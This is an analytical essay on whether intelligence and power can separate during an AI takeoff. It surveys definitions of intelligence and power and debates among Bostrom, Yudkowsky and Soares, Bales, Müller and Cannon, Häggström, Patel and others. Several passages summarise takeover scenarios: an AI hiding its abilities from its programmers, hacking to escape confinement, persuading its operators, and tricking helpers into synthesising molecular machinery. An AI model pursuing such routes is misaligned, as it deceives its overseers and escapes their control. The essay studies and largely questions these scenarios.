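# Whether intelligence and power can come apart in an AI takeoff

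## What intelligence, power and durability mean in a takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to having far greater effects on the world than people do. Researchers disagree about how long it would last and how much warning it would give. Many descriptions of a takeoff treat two changes as one. The forum glossary entry *AI Takeoff*, for example, describes a general-purpose AI that crosses some threshold of capability and becomes both superintelligent and "capable enough to control the fate of civilization". This combines an increase in how well the AI thinks with an increase in its power. To treat these as one change is to assume that a system that thinks better than people will also prevail over them. That may be true, but examining the assumption requires separate terms for intelligence and power.

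### Takeoff, superintelligence and decisive advantage

Takeoffs could differ in more than speed. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, counts a takeoff as slow if it unfolds over months or years and fast if it takes days or hours. Speed doesn't determine predictability, since capability could rise quickly along a forecast curve or slowly with occasional unexplained jumps. The systems might all be variants of one design and share any flaw in it, or they might have little in common. In a unipolar takeoff one system or organisation pulls far ahead, while in a multipolar takeoff several keep pace with each other. CeSIA treats the concentration of "power and capability" as a single question, but one firm could own the most capable model while its rivals hold most of the computers, customers and government contracts.

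Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, refers to an intellect far beyond human "cognitive performance" in virtually all domains. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead refers to systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". If tasks include winning an election or holding territory against an army, a superintelligence is powerful by definition, and the question of how it became powerful doesn't arise. Bostrom's definition covers only cognition, so it leaves open whether a superintelligence would be powerful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also refers only to cognition when it defines artificial general intelligence, the stage before superintelligence, as AI that performs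 most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including by force. The term describes relative power. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have secured world domination in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Domination may also require safety from attack, now and later, in addition to the ability to destroy. Whether superintelligence would give a state such a lead is disputed. Rendall and colleagues report the fear that it could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

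### Intelligence as thinking and intelligence as success

A widely used formal definition of machine intelligence comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They went through definitions by psychologists, looked for what ten of them had in common, and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned the sentence into a formula:

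$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbol π stands for the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and a numerical reward. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most one. The sum runs over E, the set of all such environments that a computer could describe. There are infinitely many, so the sum weights each one using K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight. The left-hand side, Υ, is the agent's score. An agent scores well by doing well in most simple environments and tolerably in many complicated ones. No computer can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable, and Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition, not a test.

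IBM's chess machine Deep Blue scores very low under these weights because it excels in one environment and fails in nearly all the others. It scores below a crude learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked, usually repeats the best one, and acts at random a tenth of the time.

A high intelligence score also does not guarantee a good outcome on a given day. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player has noticed the pattern and says yes again, and the stranger shoots them, as planned for round thirteen. The player made the better choice given the evidence, even though a less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said no and survived.

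Legg and Hutter also quote a statement by 52 experts, who describe intelligence as a "very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. They see no conflict with their own definition, which treats intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whatever those happen to be. But the difference between a capacity and its effect is central to a question about power. Two people with identical minds differ enormously in what they can bring about if one of them is rich and well connected. The formula would give both the same score, because it evaluates every agent in the same environments, and a bank balance is part of the environment. When the verbal definition, "ability to achieve goals", is applied to a real company or AI system, however, it also counts money, allies and position, which is easy to miss. Legg and Hutter describe agents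 with very high scores as "extremely powerful and general".

This report distinguishes intelligence from goal-achieving ability. Intelligence means cognitive capability, or how well a system reasons, learns, plans and solves problems, whether or not it succeeds in its goals. Goal-achieving ability means how much of what an agent wants it can bring about with its tools, resources, allies and position as well as its intelligence. Some critics say that arguments for AI risk start with intelligence and switch to goal-achieving ability by the end.

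Researchers also disagree about whether intelligence is one quantity. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) places AI researchers on a spectrum. Realists, with Legg and Hutter among the clearest examples, think intelligence is a single capacity by which one could in principle rank ants, people and machines. Pluralists see many capacities, each bound to the surroundings in which it developed. Desert ants, for example, get home across featureless ground by keeping track of distance and direction. This method would serve them badly in a forest, and a pluralist knows of no scale that ranks it above or below steering by landmarks. Oldenburg and colleagues admit that, under pluralism, every strategy that works in its niche starts to count as intelligent, so the word stops distinguishing anything.

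This dispute matters less for a takeoff than it might seem, because one can compare AI with people without a single scale of intelligence, taking one kind of work at a time, such as proving theorems, writing software or planning a campaign. These comparisons will not always agree. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of models in 2024 that solved complex physics problems but could not reliably count the r's in "strawberry".

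### Power as an ability

Philosophers disagree about power at least as much as psychologists do about intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes the main divide as between power *over* others and power *to* do things. The sociologist Max Weber and the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in the first sense. For Weber, it was the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Thomas Hobbes used the second sense when he called a person's power the present means of obtaining some future good, and Hanna Pitkin notes that the word is related to French and Latin verbs meaning "to be able". Amy Allen and, in later work, Steven Lukes treat power over others as one kind of power to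 do things: the capacity to impose one's will. Pitkin thinks the two are different concepts that should not be merged.

Lukes also came to hold that power is a capacity that may never be exercised. On that view, an AI system that could override its operators has power over them even while it does what they ask. Iris Marion Young, drawing on Michel Foucault, argued instead that power exists only in action and is a relation between people, not something they possess in larger or smaller amounts. She has a point that power is not a possession, since how much power a system has depends on whom it faces and which institutions support it. But if we counted power only when it was exercised, we would recognize a takeover only after it had started. Power is therefore best understood as the ability to change the world and to prevail when others resist, whether or not its holder ever uses it.

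### When a gain for AI is a loss for people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (*The Philosophical Quarterly*, 2025), Adam Bales asks whether people would have less power if AI systems became very powerful. He grants for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek power and get it, and that their goals include no respect for human flourishing.

Bales distinguishes the power to do things from illegitimate power over someone, which he calls domination. Domination always has a victim, so when one party gains it, another loses power. But several parties can gain the power to do things at once. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and the patients gain power too, since healthy people can do more. Bales thinks these two meanings are confused in the argument that whenever one party gains power another loses it, AI will gain power, and so people will probably be among the losers.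 The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that resources such as money and technology help with almost any goal, and this reason concerns the power to do things rather than domination.

So the loss has to be argued for separately, and Bales distinguishes three kinds. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives, with food, shelter, company and some meaning. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation. One kind of loss can occur without another. In one of his scenarios, humans keep most of Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there in which humanity has no say.

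AI systems might seize control of people in order to use their labour or to stop them interfering. The systems would have reason to do this only if they fell within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower humans but not so strong that human work is useless to them and human resistance harmless. The argument is also easiest to make if force works better than trade. Bales doubts that it always would, since even the winner of a war suffers losses and people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled. AI systems might also endanger people by acquiring the land, energy and materials that people need. This danger doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because it doesn't depend on whether people are useful or dangerous to the systems. It depends on whether the systems have goals so broad in scale and time that no quantity of resources satisfies them, which Bales considers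 an open empirical question.

Bales ends with ten claims that support the case for radical disempowerment, though he does not think all of them must hold. Four are about goals: that some AI systems will have them, that some of the goals will be broad, that people will not control them well enough, and that pursuing power will help achieve them. Three are about context: the Goldilocks zone, the advantage of force over trade, and whether AI systems gain power in ways that deprive others of it. The last three explain why AI systems would be able to succeed, and are the most relevant to whether power requires intelligence: AI systems would be much more capable than people at relevant tasks, they would outnumber people, and people would voluntarily hand them a great deal of power. Bales thus counts numbers and delegation as sources of power separate from superior ability. He considers the existing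 arguments for the strongest of his ten claims speculative and the matter unsettled.

Disempowerment is a general term for people losing the ability to steer their own future, whether suddenly or gradually. It is closest to Bales's disenfranchisement but covers more than his paper does, since he sets aside the slow case in which a world full of AI becomes too complex for people to understand and shape.

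### Durability

Durability is how hard it is to remove a system, or to change its aims, once it is in place. A system can be durable without being intelligent. The viruses that cause the common cold neither reason nor plan, but no government has eradicated them, because they infect millions of people at once and keep changing. A constitution cannot think either, but the United States Constitution has outlived everyone who wrote it, and an amendment normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. A durable system can also have very little power. A constitution has effect only as far as judges and officials are willing to enforce it, and some stand unamended for decades while the government ignores them. Power can also exist without durability, since the leader of a coup can command the army and the capital in the morning and be in prison that night.

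An AI system can be harder to remove than its aims are to change, or the reverse. Operators might be able to change a model's aims overnight by retraining it, yet be unable to switch it off without closing a hospital. Or they might be able to delete every copy but know of no training method that changes its aims. The extreme form of durability is lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of aims, can persist almost indefinitely.

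### What an AI system needs besides ability

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) begin their October failure-mode analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by observing that a system may excel at mathematics or software engineering and still have little influence beyond the setting where people use it. They describe a system's potential to act on the world along five dimensions. The right-hand column relates each dimension to the terms above.

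| Dimension | What it covers | Relation to intelligence, power and durability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Performance at tasks such as scientific reasoning, technical execution and planning | Mostly intelligence |
| Strategic competence | Anticipating how others will respond, allocating resources, revising plans that fail | Intelligence at work among opponents |
| Autonomy | How far the system chooses and carries out actions without human approval | A source of power |
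| Access | The tools, interfaces and people through which its output reaches the world | A source of power |
| Persistence | How long, and how continuously, its activity runs | Bears on durability |

Task capability and strategic competence overlap, as Sienicki and Sienicki accept, but solving a technical problem differs from acting when other agents resist. A system could design a better battery than any engineer and still lose a patent dispute to a rival's lawyers. Autonomy and access depend on how a system is deployed, not on its mind. The same model is equally intelligent in a sealed test environment and inside a company's payment system, but it can do far more damage in the payment system.

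Persistence is a little different from durability, which can be observed only when somebody tries to stop a system. A service can run for years only because of scheduled execution and an organisation's habits, and still stop at a single command.

In their conceptual scheme, Sienicki and Sienicki write a system's potential as an unspecified function of the five dimensions, with no scales or weights, so the scheme cannot show how much intelligence contributes compared with access. They similarly describe what they call effective power, which depends on cognitive capabilities, autonomy, resources, delegated authority, coordination and the surrounding institutions. They do not require every ingredient to be present, so the scheme allows for a system with modest abilities and a great deal of authority, as well as a highly intelligent system with no authority.

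### The two separations

In one kind of separation, AI systems become more powerful than people, or harder to remove, without thinking better than people do. For example, software that approves payments for most of a country's banks might reason no better than a competent clerk, yet decide within milliseconds who can pay the rent. If the banks had let their clerks go years earlier, switching the software off would stop most payments, and people couldn't shop. AI systems could also reach this position through evolution rather than delegation. Evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that copy themselves with inherited variation so that natural selection can act on them, might spread and persist much as cold viruses do.

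The other separation is greater intelligence without power, which poses a quite different problem of control. Intelligence changes the world only through conversion, the process of turning it into power through technology, money, persuasion or organisation. Conversion can stall at a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process because more intelligence does not speed it up. For example, a medical AI might design, in one afternoon, a drug no human chemist would have found, but have no authority to order a trial. Even if its owners ordered one, patients might have to take the drug for years before anyone knew whether it was safe long term, and a more intelligent AI would also have to wait.

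## The view that greater intelligence brings power

Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that a bottleneck such as a drug trial would keep it from power for long. They point out that humans have used their intelligence to overcome worse obstacles. In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky describes our ancestors as a sceptical observer might have seen them five million years ago. They lacked the claws, shells or venom of other animals, their soft fingers were too weak to break a tree, and their bodies could never get hot enough to melt metal. The observer would have ruled out their descendants ever making steel, let alone building nuclear weapons or editing DNA. Since humans went on to do all three, Yudkowsky sees no reason to think that an AI with an internet connection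 could do nothing interesting until someone built it a robot body.

People often object that intelligence is no match for a gun, that success also takes charisma, or that an AI would have no money. Yudkowsky replies that people invented guns and money by thinking, and that charisma comes from the brain too. He thinks sceptics picture a professor who couldn't survive outside a university, when they should picture the species that walked on the Moon. He is right about where guns came from, but humanity took a very long time to invent them, and the fact that chemistry produced gunpowder doesn't help a brilliant chemist facing an armed robber. The achievements of human thought over our whole history tell us little about what one agent can achieve by thinking in a single conflict.

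Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, makes the argument more cautiously. He thinks humans dominate the planet mainly because their brains have slightly more faculties than other animals' brains, which lets them pass on culture more efficiently and build up knowledge over generations. He infers that anything much more intelligent than people would plausibly be "potentially extremely powerful", because it could gather knowledge faster, invent sooner and plan better. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hedge much less. They call human intelligence "the source of all our power" and are "very very sure" that a superintelligence could beat humanity in a fight even if it started with fairly limited resources.

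They don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the book's online supplement, compares the problem to playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. A human opponent can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win.

### Six routes from thought to power

Bostrom doubts that we could infer what a superintelligence would be able to do from a test score. If we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could accomplish. He instead lists six strategically useful tasks and calls outstanding ability at any of them a superpower. *Superintelligence 8* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains that he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

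Bostrom's most detailed example, taken from Yudkowsky, concerns new technology. An AI works out which strings of DNA would produce proteins with the functions it wants, and emails them to laboratories that make DNA to order. It then pays, blackmails or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker, and builds better machines. Bostrom notes that only the molecular design takes more than human intelligence. The plan also requires laboratories willing to fill the order, a gullible helper, and molecules that behave as the AI calculated.

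Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have its greatest advantage in the fields people understand least, such as biology. They imagine sending a simplified refrigerator design back a thousand years. A blacksmith could build it from the drawings and still be astonished by the cold air, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. The designer would know this because earlier scientists had measured it. To surprise today's biologists in the same way, an AI would need facts about cells that they don't know. It might deduce many of these from published data, though nobody knows how many, and it would need a laboratory to find the rest.

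Some weapons also require scarce materials. Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium and bioweapons require a wet lab, but cyberweapons require only a computer.

Hacking requires fewer material resources than other routes to power. Bostrom suggests that an AI could use it to escape confinement, steal money and computing power, or hijack military robots. Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples of how much an attacker can do with very little. Security researchers have recovered a secret encryption key by pointing an iPhone camera at a power light, because the electricity used for encryption varies slightly with the key. A computer with no Wi-Fi hardware can send radio signals to nearby phones by reading its own memory at the right frequencies. Even so, a hacker needs flaws that nobody has fixed and a target worth controlling.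 An AI would gain much less power by breaking into a library catalogue than into a bank, where it could move money.

Money can buy most of what the other routes require. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Truth Terminal, a language model that somebody connected to the social network X, where it began asking for money to rent its own server. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Someone then donated another cryptocurrency, which the model promoted to its followers, and by the time Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about it, its holdings were worth about $51 million on paper, though trying to sell them would have wiped out most of that value. This example is odd support for the view that intelligence brings power. Truth Terminal got rich by amusing people who had money, not by outthinking Andreessen, and it did so with much less intelligence than the system Yudkowsky and Soares fear would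 have. They themselves describe the AI of early 2025 as "shallow".

An AI with money would also need people to keep accepting that money. Yudkowsky jokes that bees won't sell honey for an electronic funds transfer. A commenter on Grace's post argued that if one AI trader came to dominate the stock market, people would close the electronic exchanges and make buyers sign for their shares in person.

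An AI could use persuasion to recruit human helpers or win over the operators who keep it confined. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that an AI that understood the brain well enough might create "reasoning illusions", which would produce errors of thought as reliably as optical illusions produce errors of sight, though they admit this may be impossible. Ordinary persuasion requires an audience that includes someone with the authority to do what the AI wants. Convincing a night guard, for example, would not get a missile launched. Persuasion is also more likely to work if nobody equally persuasive is arguing the other side.

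Strategy means choosing among the other routes and combining them. Bostrom's AI would plan for distant goals and hide its abilities from its programmers until it no longer needed secrecy. To do this, it would need good information about its opponents and weak monitoring by its owners. It would also need a situation in which cleverness makes a difference, since nobody can outplay a competent opponent at noughts and crosses. AISafety.info, an introductory site, accepts this condition and replies that the real world offers a vast number of possible strategies. That is true in general, but an AI on an isolated computer with one careful operator has far fewer strategies than one that runs a company.

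In the last of Bostrom's routes, an AI improves itself. He expects that an AI good enough at AI research would acquire all the other superpowers, since it could build whatever mental skills it lacked. Self-improvement takes computing power, access to the system's own code or training, and experiments to check that each change worked. Whether it could continue through better software alone affects how fast a takeoff would be, but at any speed it would produce only more intelligence, which the AI would still have to convert into power by one of the other five routes.

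Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares all accept that intelligence alone isn't enough to bring power. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", but adds that it would need some way to act, and that one human accomplice would probably be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI in a datacenter dropped into the year 10,000 BC might struggle to affect anything. They argue that today's world, with billions of connected phones and people who will do almost anything for pay, makes everything else an AI needs so easy to get that only intelligence is scarce. The view therefore depends partly on conditions in the world, some of which people can change. For instance, DNA laboratories could refuse orders from customers they can't identify.

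### Why a lead matters

An AI's power would also depend on its opponents. Bostrom's takeover scenario begins with a superintelligence that has no equals yet, so its makers must be well ahead of everyone else. He looks at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the satellite launcher, and finds that the second country took between about one month and five years to catch up with the first.

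A short lead could still be decisive if progress sped up near the end. Suppose an AI takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to become a superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then have a superintelligence while its rival was still three months short of the point where rapid self-improvement begins. If progress were steady instead, the rival would be halfway from human level to superintelligence, and might have enough capable AI to resist.

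Those with a large lead might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have been able to gain a decisive military advantage, but it did not try to rule the world. He gives several reasons a human organisation might hold back, including the losses a war would bring, uncertainty about the result, and the danger that conspirators would turn on each other. He expects these concerns to restrain an AI less, since a single unified system would have no disloyal members. But an AI made of many copies would be unified only if the copies stayed loyal to one another.

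### The comparison with chimpanzees

The argument that people most often give for the whole view compares humans with other apes. Bostrom says that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. AISafety.info says that humans would defeat all the world's chimpanzees even if the two sides were equal in number. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Humans have far more power than chimpanzees.
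2. They have it because they are more intelligent.
3. The same holds for other agents, so a large enough lead in intelligence brings a comparable lead in power.
4. A superintelligence would have at least as large a lead over humans as humans have over chimpanzees.
5. Therefore, a superintelligence would have at least as much power over humans as humans have over chimpanzees.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. In support of the fourth, Bostrom suggests that the gap between a superintelligence and a person might be more like the gap between a person and a beetle. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a computer could run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster than a brain, even if it needed a thousand transistor switches to do the work of one neuron firing. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times. At that speed, a computer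 could do a century of thinking about a drug trial in four days, but this would not produce the trial's results.

The second premise faces an objection from history. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived in small bands with stone tools. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago, while brains stayed much the same throughout. Critics conclude that the enormous growth in human power since then came from culture, meaning the knowledge, tools and institutions that each generation inherits and adds to. Harvard Magazine (2023) reports an argument by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who points to European explorers stranded in places such as the Arctic and Australia. Local people had lived in these places for thousands of years, but the explorers often couldn't find food or make suitable clothes. They had the same kind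 of brain as the locals but had not inherited their knowledge. Henrich also thinks that human brains grew because people needed to spread cultural knowledge, which reverses the usual order of cause and effect.

Defenders can reply that culture depended on a change in the brain. Chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate technology and have built nothing like a boat. One commenter on Grace's post described people of 20,000 years ago as closer in capability to chimpanzees than to modern humans. Another answered that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. This is a good reply, and Bostrom's version of the argument already has intelligence working through culture. But it doesn't establish which mental change mattered. Another commenter listed three candidates from the research literature: handling symbols, processing nested structures such as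 those in grammar, and sharing goals with others. If the third was decisive, people overtook other apes by cooperating, and a machine that was merely better at solving problems would lack the decisive ability.

A second reply is that an AI wouldn't have to wait for culture to accumulate. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers train AI systems on a significant part of all human knowledge, and the systems retain much of it. Developers can also copy a successful system, whereas Einstein's talent died with him. This answers the worry about delay, but it doesn't show that the AI would end up ahead, because people have the same libraries as well as the laboratories, armies and courts. Some of culture also isn't written down, so a stranded explorer with a trunk full of books might still not know which local plants were safe to eat.

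The third premise generalises from a single case. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who observes that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, but that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants have much larger and more complex brains, but mice don't live at their mercy. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* similarly finds no general rule among animals that the smarter species wins. Its author thinks that humans have crossed some qualitative divide, and considers it an open question whether AI would cross another. One such divide may be the ability to build up knowledge over generations, which humans already have.

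Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an Aztec warrior who watches the first Spanish ship arrive and cannot imagine a stick that kills whomever it points at. They also imagine an army of 1825 facing an army of 2025 through a portal in time. Both examples show that a side with better technology can win in ways the other side could not have foreseen. But the Spanish were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, and people in 2025 had much the same brains as people in 1825, so the winners' advantage came from technology they had inherited. Applying either example to AI requires a separate argument that a superintelligence could develop such technology before people caught up or stopped it.

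### When the definition does the work

Some versions of the argument don't rely on comparing humans with apes, because they define intelligence as success. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) adopt Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals, and call it the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. AISafety.info counts "any traits that go into making effective decisions" as intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome, and a superintelligence as much better than any human at almost every problem of either kind. If steering includes getting past people who resist, a superintelligence has power by definition, and the claim that greater intelligence brings power is a tautology.

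There is nothing wrong with such a definition in itself. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the online supplement, compares the word "intelligence" to the word "engine". Rocket engines and hamster muscles have little in common inside, but both are engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. But nobody can tell that a strange machine is an engine until they see whether it moves something. Similarly, nobody can tell that an AI is superintelligent in this sense until they see what it can steer, and by then they no longer need the definition to predict its power.

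The Stockfish comparison has the same limit. We can predict that Stockfish will win because it has won many games, all on the same kind of board and with equal pieces at the start. A strong player who begins without a queen may well lose to a weaker one. No AI has a comparable record of taking power from people, and the sides would not start equal.

Companies train AI on particular kinds of work rather than on "achieving goals in general", and much of that work is coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. If intelligence means cognitive capability, then a model that writes better software than any programmer and proves theorems that generations of mathematicians couldn't is far more intelligent than people, at least in those fields. But we can't infer from this definition whether the model could also win an election or run a war, because the definition doesn't specify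 which abilities come with which others.

Bostrom gives a reason to expect greater intelligence to bring power. He thinks an early AI might resemble a gifted but unworldly programmer, but he warns against assuming it would stay that way, since a system skilled enough at AI research could also give itself political judgement. This causal claim could be false. An AI can find out within seconds that a program fails its tests and try again, whereas a political strategy may take years to fail, and the AI may never learn which part was wrong. Having so little feedback would make political skill harder to build, though a very good model of human behaviour might partly make up for it.

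### Müller and Cannon's charge

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the standard argument for AI risk changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through. In their reconstruction, the argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Together these are supposed to show that AI endangers humanity's existence, because an uncontrollable system might have a goal that people wouldn't survive.

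Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise concerns general intelligence, which humans have and an AI could have more of. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which finds good means to a goal but never questions the goal. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. An AI that could think only about moves in Go would be like the soldier and would threaten nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But they argue that a system able to think this broadly should also be able to think about ethics and realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

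The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about ethics, since it could think about anything people can. But it would need a standard for judging whether a new goal was better, and the standard it has is its present goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and considers protecting ecosystems instead, would compare how many paperclips each goal would produce. It would normally keep the goal it has, but Häggström allows for exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy its paperclips, but promised it a vast number of them in return for changing its goal, it would change its goal to get more paperclips.

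Häggström accepts that the reply fails if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: moral truths exist independently of anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. Even if they are, people might not be safe, since the true morality could favour replacing them with something happier.

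Häggström has the stronger argument about goals. A person can understand a religion's rules without feeling bound by them, and Müller and Cannon's paper doesn't show that an AI would have to be different. Timing is also a problem for them, because an AI might question its goal only after pursuing it for a very long time. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion they started about their paper, one commenter imagined an AI that covers whole galaxies with computers to study Go and reflects only 30 million years later that Go doesn't matter.

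But neither side does much to defend the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control. Müller and Cannon accept it as true of general intelligence. When a commenter objected that most people who worry about AI say only that it *could* escape control, they agreed that the argument might not need the stronger claim. Häggström says that enough instrumental intelligence is just what an AI would need to maximise paperclips, because such intelligence is defined as being good at achieving goals. This again settles the matter by definition, but a real AI trying to make paperclips would also need steel, and the people who own the steel might refuse to sell it.

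## The view that power comes from tools, institutions and trust

Some writers think an agent's power comes mainly from its tools, from the institutions behind it and from people who trust it enough to do what it asks. For example, an AI that makes paperclips needs steel. If the steel's owners can stop the AI by refusing to sell to it, its power depends on them as well as on its own intelligence. On this view, a large gain in intelligence might bring only a small gain in power.

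### Authority over other people

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls once defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, much as Legg and Hutter do. The person he was talking to replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel admits that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, a definition that would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

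If intelligence is defined more narrowly, for instance as skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Patel suspects, without giving figures, that extreme power correlates with this skill even less than with height. He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers isolate strategic reasoning. A president has power because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, which gives him the authority to direct officials and soldiers. A candidate who narrowly loses the election is as intelligent as before the vote but doesn't get that authority.

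Stalin is an awkward example for Patel because he had to win his authority. He became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, used the post to appoint people who would owe him loyalty, and spent the next several years outmanoeuvring rivals such as Trotsky, who was a better writer and speaker. Choosing allies and anticipating opponents are cognitive work, just as algebra is. Stalin's career suggests that the thinking that wins power differs from the thinking that makes a good physicist, and that it needs resources to work with, such as the party jobs he could hand out.

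A reader who replied to Patel on the EA Forum argues that an AI trained on the right data could have both a great physicist's understanding of technology and Trump's intuition for people. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He claims only that the way AI systems are now getting smarter, through training on valuable tasks like coding, isn't strongly correlated with power. If he is right, AI systems should be far ahead of people at programming but much less far ahead in social skills. Even an AI with superb social skills would have to win authority, and since no country would let it stand for president, it would have to work through a person who could.

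### Individuals and groups

Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ only modestly predicts their income, while a nation's average score strongly predicts how well the nation does. Patel's explanation is that intelligence benefits other people. Smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organise projects as complicated as making semiconductors. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had a great many people like him, which helped it build a global empire.

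The national half of this comparison rests on disputed data. The best-known collection of national IQ scores, by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, relied on small, unrepresentative samples for many countries. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010 and concluded that Lynn and Vanhanen had put the averages much too low, partly because they left out samples with higher scores. International school tests use better samples but cover fewer poor countries. Whichever scores one uses, wealth is partly a cause of higher scores, since rich countries can afford the schooling and nutrition that raise them. Correlations between averages also tend to be stronger than correlations between individuals, because good and bad luck cancel out in an average. Trevithick's example doesn't depend on these data, because everyone who used his engine could benefit from it whether or not he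 did.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a similar point about weapons. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann joined it. Grace infers that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than any one person to outdo a project of that size. Her argument is about a small number of AI systems only modestly better than people, and she accepts that many of them working together could make great progress.

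Patel's critic on the EA Forum imagines thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI, all pursuing the same goals. To do something complicated, people have to bring together others with different skills and interests, and whoever is best at directing them ends up with the power. Copies of one AI could skip most of this. They would have less need of a leader with Trump's talents because they would have less to disagree about.

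But this reduces only the copies' need to trust each other. A thousand copies in perfect agreement still need a bank's approval to open an account, and they run on computers that somebody else owns and can switch off. Patel expects collective AI to matter more than a lone genius. He thinks it will take the form of automated firms that outcompete everyone else by ordinary means.

### People with AI as the comparison

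In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI's impact depends on power and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Like the critics who credit culture with humanity's rise, they think people became more powerful through better knowledge and tools rather than better brains. They regard AI as one more tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control.

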